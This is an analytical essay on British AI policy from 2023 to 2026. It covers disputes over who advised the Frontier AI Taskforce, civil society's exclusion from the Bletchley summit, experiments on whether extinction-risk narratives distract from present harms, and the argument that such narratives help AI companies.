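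If this was typical, an official who consulted ten researchers in the field might hear ten similar answers and mistake them for independent opinions.

Some reviewers had told Cremer and Kemp that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach either did not exist or was not dominant. William MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry for what they had gone through and offered to fund thorough criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Other readers praised the offer. It was generous, but anyone who accepted it would depend on the people they were criticising.

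Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and their account relies on private conversations that nobody else can check. Kemp kept working at Cambridge and criticising the movement, so dissent was possible. But researchers who kept quiet would have left no public record, and Cremer said that several had privately thanked her and Kemp for saying what they would not. The complaint applies best to the specialist safety groups among the taskforce's partners, and does not apply to the director of GCHQ.

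### The closure of the data ethics board

The CDEI's advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, two days after Hogarth announced his own. Its eight members included Chowdhury, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the interim chair, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. The government made no public announcement, and The Record first reported the closure in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

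"Sacks" is too strong a word, because the members' terms had run out. Ministers announced the board's new membership on 10 September 2021, according to UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), and the board closed one day short of two years later. Dunn (2023) had written in January, in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, that Lawrence would take over as chair until September.

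Ministers could have renewed the board members' terms. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* quotes a former member as saying there was "certainly an option for the board to continue". In August, officials had told members that they preferred to call on individual experts from a pool. Lawrence said he had "strong suspicions" about the decision, which nobody had discussed with him beforehand.

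DSIT replied that the appointments had been for a fixed term and that it was now using "a broader group of expertise" from across the department, as well as former board members. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) records that Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October. The board's eight members had come through the public appointments process, and they published minutes. The broader group may well contain more people, but when an official rings one expert at a time, outsiders cannot find out what the expert advised. The public knows about the narrow definition of "safety" only because the board asked about it in a minuted meeting.

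The same minutes record board members' worry that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" would take staff away from a project on algorithmic transparency, which helps public bodies explain how they use algorithms. They also warned John Whittingdale, the minister who attended, that the summit's framing could be divisive. The anonymous former member told Computer Weekly that it was easy to focus on existential risks because that "avoids having to consider the detail of what is happening now". Marion Oswald wrote in a farewell post, CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), that governments needed "expert, constructive, critical friends".

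None of this shows that the taskforce's supporters got rid of a rival. A former senior official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", and blamed years of political upheaval in which the CDEI had answered to four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Ministers had lost interest in the CDEI before they became interested in frontier risk. The CDEI itself carried on, and that October it launched a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. The taskforce also hired Chowdhury within weeks of the board's closure, which would have been strange if officials had wanted to silence it.

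### Scarce skills and the claim of wide consultation

Hogarth's main defence was that hardly anyone could do the work. He told the Lords committee that he had recruited ten people with frontier expertise, and that companies would pay such people ten times as much. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute and a former civil servant, agreed that government struggled to find, especially quickly, people who understood the subject.

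Lawrence was sitting beside them and felt "a little annoyed" to hear about a lack of expertise. He had worked with the government for seven years. The government had funded a £30 million research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems, and had recently announced £30 million for another on responsible AI, which received little attention. Lawrence told the peers that he was "very supportive" of the general approach, but warned that a central team of specialists can absorb new expertise quickly and usually struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

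Hogarth and Lawrence were partly talking about different skills. Few people in 2023 had trained or tested the largest language models, and most of those worked for the companies that the taskforce wanted to check. Many more understood machine learning and how public bodies use it. Hogarth needed people from the first group to run his tests, and he had good reason to recruit them wherever he could, including from organisations with effective altruist donors. Scarcity does not explain the makeup of the advisory board, however. Its members included a GP and the director of GCHQ, who were appointed for other expertise, and the taskforce could have added an ethicist or an employment lawyer without competing with OpenAI to hire them.

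Ministers also said that they had consulted widely. City A.M.'s *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan* reported that the AI minister, when asked how the public could take part in decisions about AI, said that a survey for the national AI strategy had received more than 400 responses and that more than 400 people and organisations had commented on the white paper. The article found this answer unsatisfactory, and noted that the only part of the summit preparations open to the public was a question-and-answer session on X and LinkedIn.

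The four hundred responses concerned other plans, namely the 2021 strategy and the white paper, which came out before the taskforce had a chair or a focus on safety. In October the government said that the work of three new partners would feed into discussions with civil-society groups, companies and researchers, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*. Those groups could then comment on the taskforce's findings, but the taskforce had already decided which risks to look for.

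## The complaint that civil society was shut out of the Bletchley summit

The argument over who advised the taskforce soon shifted to who could attend the summit. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak.

### The open letter

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, organised the letter with two campaign groups. Connected by Data wants communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. Open Rights Group defends privacy and free expression online.

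The TUC published the full letter, about 300 words long, with its press release. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They described a closed-door event preoccupied with "speculation" about remote existential risks, and objected that the companies building frontier AI were also trying to shape its rules. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, who could lose their jobs because of an algorithm or be unfairly profiled by a lender because of their postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the small businesses and artists losing out as a few technology companies gained power.

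The demands were vaguer than the complaints. The signatories wanted a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law, ask for a particular number of places or tell Sunak to drop frontier AI from the agenda. Someone who took the risk of extinction seriously could have signed, because the signatories argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

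The letter does not mention effective altruism, longtermism or any philanthropic donor. Its signatories blamed technology companies, as did the TUC's Kate Bell, who said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping AI. The signatories agreed with the reporters who had traced effective altruist money to the taskforce that existential risk was getting too much attention, but they explained that attention differently. The letter is good evidence that many organisations disliked the summit's agenda, but it does not support the claim that effective altruists wrote that agenda.

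The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the Open Data Institute and the AI Now Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists among the British unions, along with the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers. Few of those workers can have had a view on the summit.

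Two signatories had held government advisory posts. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an expert committee that had advised ministers on AI strategy. Neil Lawrence had been interim chair of the data ethics board that closed in September. He had told the Lords that he supported the government's general approach, so he may have objected more to how ministers were running the summit than to their interest in frontier AI.

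British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* reported that the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute had both signed, but the organisers never said so. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Connected by Data's version of the press release, listed only "individuals associated to" the two bodies. The mistake is easy to make, but it matters because the Turing Institute was helping ministers consult people before the summit and had a place at Bletchley itself.

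### How the government chose its guests

Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit with the diplomat Jonathan Black, explained the invitations on X in early October. He said attendance would be limited to about 100, partly because Bletchley Park is small and partly because he wanted a focused discussion. "This means making very tough decisions about invitations!" he wrote, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The places would be split roughly equally among ministers from around the world, heads of AI companies, academics and "representatives of international civil society".

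Many start-ups and investors wanted to attend, but Clifford told them that only companies "building the most powerful models" would get in. He denied that this would let the largest firms "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. In his view, companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, which would leave everyone else freer to innovate.

Some of the first objections came from business. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that ministers could not regulate well without hearing from start-ups. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, feared a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, was more concerned that the government had made the agenda too narrow. His institute was invited,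 so an invitation would not have satisfied every critic.

The government also withheld the guest list. The Citizens asked DSIT for it several times in October and was told that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance". Officials called this entirely normal for such a summit, and governments do often withhold guest lists for security reasons or because ministers have yet to confirm. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023) described the refusals and predicted that civil society would have no part in the second day, when Sunak was to meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts". Because of the secrecy, the organisers of the open letter were protesting about a list that the public had not seen.

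### The guest list

The list came out on 31 October, the day after the letter and the day before the summit, as the update log on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) shows. It names organisations, not people. The government's list puts universities and civil society under one heading, which makes civil society look larger than it was. Separating them gives these numbers:

| Type of organisation | Number listed |
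|---|---|
| Governments, not counting the UK | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations, such as the UN and the OECD | 7 |
| Companies and related industry bodies | 40 |
| Universities and parts of universities | 17 |
| Academies, research institutes and research programmes | 8 |
| Think tanks, campaign groups, funders and similar bodies | 18 |
| Others listed under academia and civil society | 3 |
| **Total** | **120** |

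The last three are ARIA (a British government agency), the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Somebody else might sort a few entries differently, but the general picture would not change. Clifford had suggested that civil society would make up about a quarter of the summit. A quarter of 120 is 30, but the list has 18 civil-society bodies, fewer than half the number of companies.

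The companies did not all fit Clifford's description either. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, and found that half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were building the most powerful models, but the German defence start-up Helsing, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, Salesforce and Sony were not. The organisers may have had good reasons for each invitation, but once they had invited companies that used AI or sold services around it, they could no longer say that the subject was too narrow to include a trade union.

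The letter was right that the list left out groups that speak for citizens. The list included no unions, and Amnesty, Liberty and Privacy International were missing, as was any organisation of benefit claimants, patients, tenants or people the police had misidentified. Progress' *Sunak's AI Safety Summit*, a critical reading of the list from a Labour-aligned outlet, noted "a real absence" of such groups.

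But researchers of present harms did attend. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation were there, as were the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group best known for work on racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington. Other critics attended under the names of their universities or think tanks, including Alondra Nelson, who had co-written the *Science* article against a purely technical approach to AI safety. AI Now and Mozilla had also signed the open letter. The letter's phrase "selective and limited" fairly describes civil society's presence at the summit. Computer Weekly's paraphrase, that communities and workers affected by AI had "no representation", is stronger than the letter, though the guest list supports it for the unions.

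Six organisations on the summit's list of participants concentrate on catastrophic risk or fund work on it: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. They made up only a twentieth of the list, and companies outnumbered them by more than six to one. But they were a third of the 18 think tanks, campaign groups and funders, which is a lot for a small field. A critic of effective altruism could fairly have pointed out that the list included Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, but not the Trades Union Congress (TUC).

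Most of the 18 came from the United States or Britain. Concordia AI, from Beijing, was a rare exception. People in poorer countries who label data for AI companies, or who live under surveillance systems bought from abroad, had hardly anyone but their governments to speak for them at Bletchley.

The count does not measure influence. A government may have sent a minister and several officials while a charity sent one person, and the list does not record who spoke or for how long. The AI Now Institute's executive director, Amba Kak, attended both days, so the Byline Times prediction about the second day was slightly wrong. The institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* describes Kak as one of three civil-society representatives at the summit table. Three people could make an argument among heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies, but were unlikely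 to set the agenda.

### The government's answer on invitations

Ministers came closest to answering the letter on 31 October, when they published a summary of their consultations alongside the guest list. They acknowledged that "attendance at the Summit itself is limited" and said that officials had therefore sought views elsewhere. Hundreds of people and organisations had taken part in 24 events, most of them attended by ministers. The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. Michelle Donelan had also hosted a roundtable with what the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called a "cross-section" of civil-society groups.

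This was a real effort, and the summary included some unwelcome opinions. Participants raised bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Some wanted the government to study how AI interacts with society as well as how models behave. One participant warned that complex rules could favour large companies, many of them foreign, and leave the UK open to regulatory capture. According to the summary, participants also "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the agenda, although officials added that nothing in it should be read as a majority view.

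It has two weaknesses as a reply to the letter. None of the six partners was a union or a campaign group, and the summary does not mention unions. Officials also began gathering these views after publishing the summit's five objectives, when the government had already chosen the subject. Donelan's department said the views had "helped shape" the discussions at Bletchley but gave no example of anything that had changed.

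### The events outside

Much of the discussion the signatories wanted took place in London that week. The largest programme was the AI Fringe, a series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, many of them at the British Library. Its purpose was to bring in "historically underrepresented" communities and to look beyond frontier AI. CLTR, which had people at both the summit and the Fringe, thought the Fringe did a good job of representing a wider range of views.

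The AI Fringe included both industry and civil society. Its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and the law firm Clifford Chance, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Institute for the Future of Work. In the report the Fringe published early the next year, the civil-society contributors said that voluntary codes of the kind suggested at Bletchley do not make companies put safety first. They asked for an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their own decisions. They also wanted the new AI Safety Institute to test products where people use them, such as in hospitals. The industry contributors agreed with part of the complaint about the summit. They accepted that existential risks were important, but wanted the government to prioritise the public's concerns about AI's current effects.

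Connected by Data, one of the letter's organisers, used the Fringe for an experiment. It brought together 11 members of the public from across England as a People's Panel on AI. They spent four days going to sessions, questioning experts, trying out AI tools and following the news from Bletchley, and on the Friday they presented seven recommendations. According to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, they wanted:

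- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south;
- a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making";
- a campaign to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces;
- training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps paid for by employers;
- a continuing national conversation, in which the panel itself would carry on;
- a shared vision of AI that serves human needs;
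- transparency from everyone involved, for example through a version of an aircraft's black box that investigators could open when a system goes wrong.

After four days of deliberation, the panel also gave its opinion of the summit and the Fringe. Its members were pleased that the Bletchley Declaration took safety seriously and drew comparisons with nuclear power and airlines. But they thought both current harms and catastrophic risks had received too little attention. They had wanted to hear more about current harms, especially from social media, about climate change and the power of technologists, and about practical ways to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

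The organisers acknowledged that the panel's eleven members could not represent the whole country. Connected by Data, which convened the panel, had campaigned for this sort of public involvement, so the panel's call for more of it is not very surprising. But the exercise did show that people who knew little about AI on Monday could say something useful about it by Friday. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, which had a place at the summit, went to hear the panel and said that in discussions of AI "we haven't heard enough from the people".

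The Citizens held a more openly hostile event, a rival gathering called the People's AI Summit, and aimed online adverts at phones and computers around Bletchley Park. The group's *The People's AI Summit* describes the adverts, which were made with AI, as an attack on Sunak for letting Twitter, Meta and other platforms "control him". Weeks earlier, the group had blamed both effective altruism and Big Tech for the summit's agenda, but its description of the advertising campaign does not mention effective altruism.

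### Sunak, Amnesty and Harris on what counts as existential

Sunak had made the case for the agenda at the Royal Society on 26 October, four days before the letter. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) covers dangers ranging from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse to the "most unlikely but extreme" case, in which humanity loses control of AI altogether. He read out the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety had organised in May. He then said that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

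Sunak said he was acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". Effective altruist influence can be seen in the statement he quoted, since effective altruist donors had funded the organisation behind it. But Sunak said he had been persuaded by the companies' alarm, which was the part of his reasoning that the letter's signatories trusted least.

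In the speech, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how ministers could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed instead that the government test the models itself, so that companies were no longer "marking their own homework". He named civil society first among the guests he was bringing to Bletchley. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect replied that no review of AI law could work without proper consultation with workers. The article also quoted Ben Brooks of Stability AI, one of the invited companies, who complained about the attention going to "a small basket of speculative risks".

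Sunak cited the public sector "clamping down on benefit fraudsters" as one of the benefits of AI. Amnesty International, which had signed the letter, regarded the same use of AI as one of the technology's clearest dangers. In Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, Damini Satija described an automated system with "racialised impacts on the right to social security", whose victims were still waiting for justice four years later. Satija said governments tend to present such systems as technical fixes when they are often a way to cut costs. Amnesty wanted the summit to avoid "alarmist narratives" and move towards regulation based on human rights.

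The most prominent challenge to the agenda came from a guest, US Vice President Kamala Harris, who gave a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, during the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, and called those threats profound. She then described harms that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because facial recognition misidentified him. After each example she asked whether that was not existential for the person or the family. She concluded that a definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

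Taken literally, Harris's pun on "existential" confuses two ideas, because a man's loss of his health plan, however terrible for him, does not threaten humanity's future. But her moral point still holds, since the survival of the species is little comfort to someone imprisoned because of a faulty facial recognition match. In September, British officials had been using "safety" to mean long-term frontier risks. Harris, the summit's most important foreign guest, publicly rejected that meaning in her speech on its opening day.

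Harris was also tougher on companies than Sunak had been. She called their voluntary commitments "an initial step" and wanted legislation, saying that without strong oversight some firms would put profit before their customers' wellbeing. She also announced that ten foundations had pledged an initial $200 million for work such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. These were pledges rather than grants, but researchers of present harms were starting to attract philanthropic money on a scale similar to Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety.

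### How critics inside the summit judged it

After the summit, a group of attendees issued their own statement. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023) asked for "a wider range of voices and perspectives", particularly from outside the Global North. It warned that if governments treated a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk, they would concentrate power further and make rules unfit for purpose. Like the open letter, it targeted companies.

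Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations had signed the statement. It has 12 signatories, seven organisations and five individuals. Most are unsurprising, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and Alondra Nelson. CLTR also signed, despite its effective altruist donors and its access to DSIT and No 10. It would be unlikely to sign a public demand for wider participation if it had been trying to keep other voices out.

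The signatories had different concerns. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that she worried about how the summit's narrow focus would affect rules that people already needed. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution said the main conversations had left out the workers who label data for AI systems, "arguably the most essential" people in AI development. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford, wanted a process independent of the companies.

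Kak praised the agreement to let governments test models before release, but she told the leaders and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She said these few companies had gathered the data, computing power, talent and money through a business model already known to harm people's privacy. Even a small number of seats allowed civil society to make this blunt criticism directly to the companies concerned, which nobody could have done from the British Library.

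The four national academies, two of which had been the government's partners in its consultations, were milder in their criticism. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit* called for attention to AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods as well as to "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk", and pointed out that AI was not only a technical matter. Ministers told Parliament that they had brought together the world's leading powers with "major AI industry, academia and civil society organisations". This was true but did not address complaints about which organisations were included.

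### Access at later summits

Britain co-hosted the next, smaller summit with South Korea in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including the two hosts, compared with 28 at Bletchley, including the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute both took part again, so both sides of the argument still had some representation.

The later summits in France and India were larger and easier to attend. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later included a large public exhibition. Both hosts left "safety" out of the title and gave more room to subjects such as work and inclusion, which is closer to what the letter's signatories had asked for. But at an event that size, a campaigner with a pass to the exhibition hall may have no more access to the ministers'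 negotiations than the TUC had in 2023.

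## Whether a focus on extinction risk neglects present harms and helps AI companies

Critics of the Bletchley agenda made two claims, which people often conflate. The first is that talk of extinction takes attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI is already harming. The second is that it helps the companies that build the most advanced systems. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 made both, arguing that such talk "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and hinders regulation of AI's current harms. But a government could neglect present harms out of sincere fear of extinction without any company gaining, and a company could persuade ministers to adopt weak rules on bias as easily as weak rules on extinction.

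### The distraction claim

Mhairi Aitken, an ethicist at the Turing Institute, wrote in *New Scientist* in June 2023 that the warnings about extinction were scary because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about what AI does to people, not because they were true. Timnit Gebru had already criticised effective altruists' idea of AI safety in *Wired*. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

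Some people in business also supported the claim. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called long debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace". The Guardian published a similar warning from him in late October, just before the summit.

In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch explained how a focus on extinction might divert attention from present harms. In Marsh's account, catastrophes make attractive stories, so journalists covering the summit mostly repeated the government's emphasis on them, and even hostile articles tended to present the technology as unstoppable. Well-meaning technologists, meanwhile, would rather work on the newest systems than on the duller ones that decide welfare claims. Marsh also saw an imbalance in funding. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU,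 while the European AI & Society Fund, one of the main funders of civil-society work on AI, spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. This compares a whole industry with a single fund, and Marsh did not estimate how much of the lobbying was related to extinction.

Michelle Donelan had defended the summit on a podcast by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh replied that plenty of well-funded organisations were doing that work. Marsh accepted that governments should pay attention to national-security risks, even speculative ones, but wanted them to act as a counterweight to interests that already had money and power.

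Some safety researchers deny there is any imbalance of resources. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) sets out the complaints of both camps and traces many of them to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. A study of budgets cannot settle that disagreement, because people who think the chance is negligible will see any spending on it as money taken from a better cause, while people who put it at one in twenty will think the spending far too low.

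*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. People can care about both, but a government can still neglect one for the other even if nobody in it wants to, because a minister may get only one chance at an AI bill and a department has a limited number of officials.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. One version of the distraction claim is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT brought in the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. On that account, less talk of extinction would not have made the AI boom any smaller.

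### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people. Each treatment group read five headlines with opening lines, either only about existential threats from AI, only about its immediate dangers, or only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

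Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower.

| Study | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
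| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales, neither statistically significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Small rises on every measure, none statistically significant after correction |

The correction accounts for the apparent effects that researchers will find by chance when they test many hypotheses, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in the first and third studies. But participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

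The second study is the most relevant to Britain because it was the only one with British participants. It also produced the only sizeable result in the critics' favour. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, though after correction the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger American study a few weeks later did not replicate the drop, so it was probably due to chance. However, Hoes and Gilardi give a single estimate for both countries, so British readers could have reacted differently.

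The experiments are good evidence that starting to worry about extinction does not stop people worrying about bias. They are much weaker evidence about governments. Participants read five headlines in a few minutes, whereas the coverage that critics complained about went on for months. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but ministers have limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the results count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

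### Ministers' time and money

The summit is the clearest case of officials giving catastrophic risks more attention than present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers had said beforehand that they were not trying to minimise bias or job losses, but thought other international bodies and national policies could handle them better. That was a sensible way to plan a two-day summit, since an AI system that nobody could control would be a problem for every country, unlike a biased hiring tool in Leeds. But leaving such tools to national policy was less reassuring for the people they affected, because UK ministers planned no new law on them.

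Ministers had originally meant the taskforce's £100 million mainly for British AI capability, not for research on bias, so the focus on extinction risk nominally took money from industrial policy. Ministers could still have chosen to spend more of the money on present harms.

Critics have better evidence for their claim about officials' time. At a minuted meeting inside government, data ethics advisers warned that the summit and the taskforce would take staff away from algorithmic transparency. This is close to the distraction critics allege, but the advisers were expressing a fear, and the minutes do not show how many people moved or for how long. Staffing figures for each project before and after June 2023 would largely settle the question.

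The claim about law-making is weaker because ministers had already decided against new legislation in the white paper, before they took much interest in extinction. Fear of extinction cannot have caused that decision. It may have stopped them from changing their minds, though there is no way to know. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject by that summer, and a government less preoccupied with the summit might have been more willing to listen to the Trades Union Congress about an employment bill.

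American evidence from the same period gives the critics little support. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It also gave $1.1 million to Gebru's research institute. The talk of extinction did not immediately cut off funding for these groups, but foundations plan their grants well ahead, so it could have affected funding later.

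Three years later, frontier AI was taking up a good deal of the prime minister's time. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, announced that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and would soon speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Budget had put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million.

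Attention and money have gone to security, which includes some present harms, such as a hospital losing its records to hackers. Not all of this money is therefore for preventing extinction. But the announcement does not mention discrimination and surveillance at work, the harms that most of the 2023 critics cared about.

### The capture argument

The argument that fear of extinction helps AI companies makes three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that a government worried mostly about models that don't exist yet has to consult the people building them, because they know the most about them. The second is that a minister thinking about future models can put off rules for a product already on sale, so its maker carries on selling it without them. The third is that if the government eventually allows only approved companies to train advanced models,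 the firms with the most lawyers and safety staff will find approval easiest to get. If complying cost £10 million a year, a company with revenue of £10 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up with revenue of £5 million would have to close.

The AI Now Institute has focused on delay and corporate control over AI. The licensing argument became popular again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Tom Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), in the British magazine UnHerd, reported that sceptics suspected the leading companies of wanting to excite investors and frighten the public, because fear would lead to regulation, and cleverly shaped regulation would keep out competitors. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called it a "psy op".

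Ough also reported researcher Parker Thayer's point that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the work on AI safety, are both investors in Anthropic. They say they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. That motive is compatible with a financial interest, since they still get richer when the shares rise. The shares matter more to the capture argument than most of the grants that reporters traced in 2023, because a donor makes no money from a grant.

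People can accept the capture argument without dismissing extinction risk. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns on AI safety, has made a version of it. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has all the more reason to object if the companies creating the danger also decide what to do about it. Bristow and colleagues found that both camps support many of the same policies and tend to think technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously.

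Open Philanthropy responded to the charge that a focus on extinction risk helps AI companies by saying that its grantees back rules which companies oppose. The frontier-regulation paper that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took to No 10 gives this some support because it called for enforceable standards, although people from OpenAI and Microsoft had helped to write it. Tallinn has since gone further, telling the BBC on 6 December 2026 that AI training should pause, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. A pause would stop Anthropic from training the new models that its investors are presumably counting on, even if, as a cynic might say, it would also preserve the company's lead.

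The reply does not quite answer the charge, because a company can oppose a rule and still do better under it than its smaller rivals, and big companies often complain about regulations that later protect them.

The argument also assumes that AI companies all wanted the same thing. Gomez thought talk of extinction was a distraction, and so did Nick Clegg of Meta, who warned in November 2023 about present challenges being "crowded out" by speculative predictions. Neither had an obvious reason to object if such talk helped the whole industry. Meta released its models for anyone to download and stood to lose a great deal from strict controls on access. So if fear of extinction helped companies, it probably helped some at the expense of others.

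### Capture and British law

Britain is a poor example of the licensing version because it never introduced licences or passed any other binding law on frontier AI. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. If OpenAI or Anthropic had hoped that the taskforce would lead to a British licence that kept out their competitors, this had not happened more than three years later.

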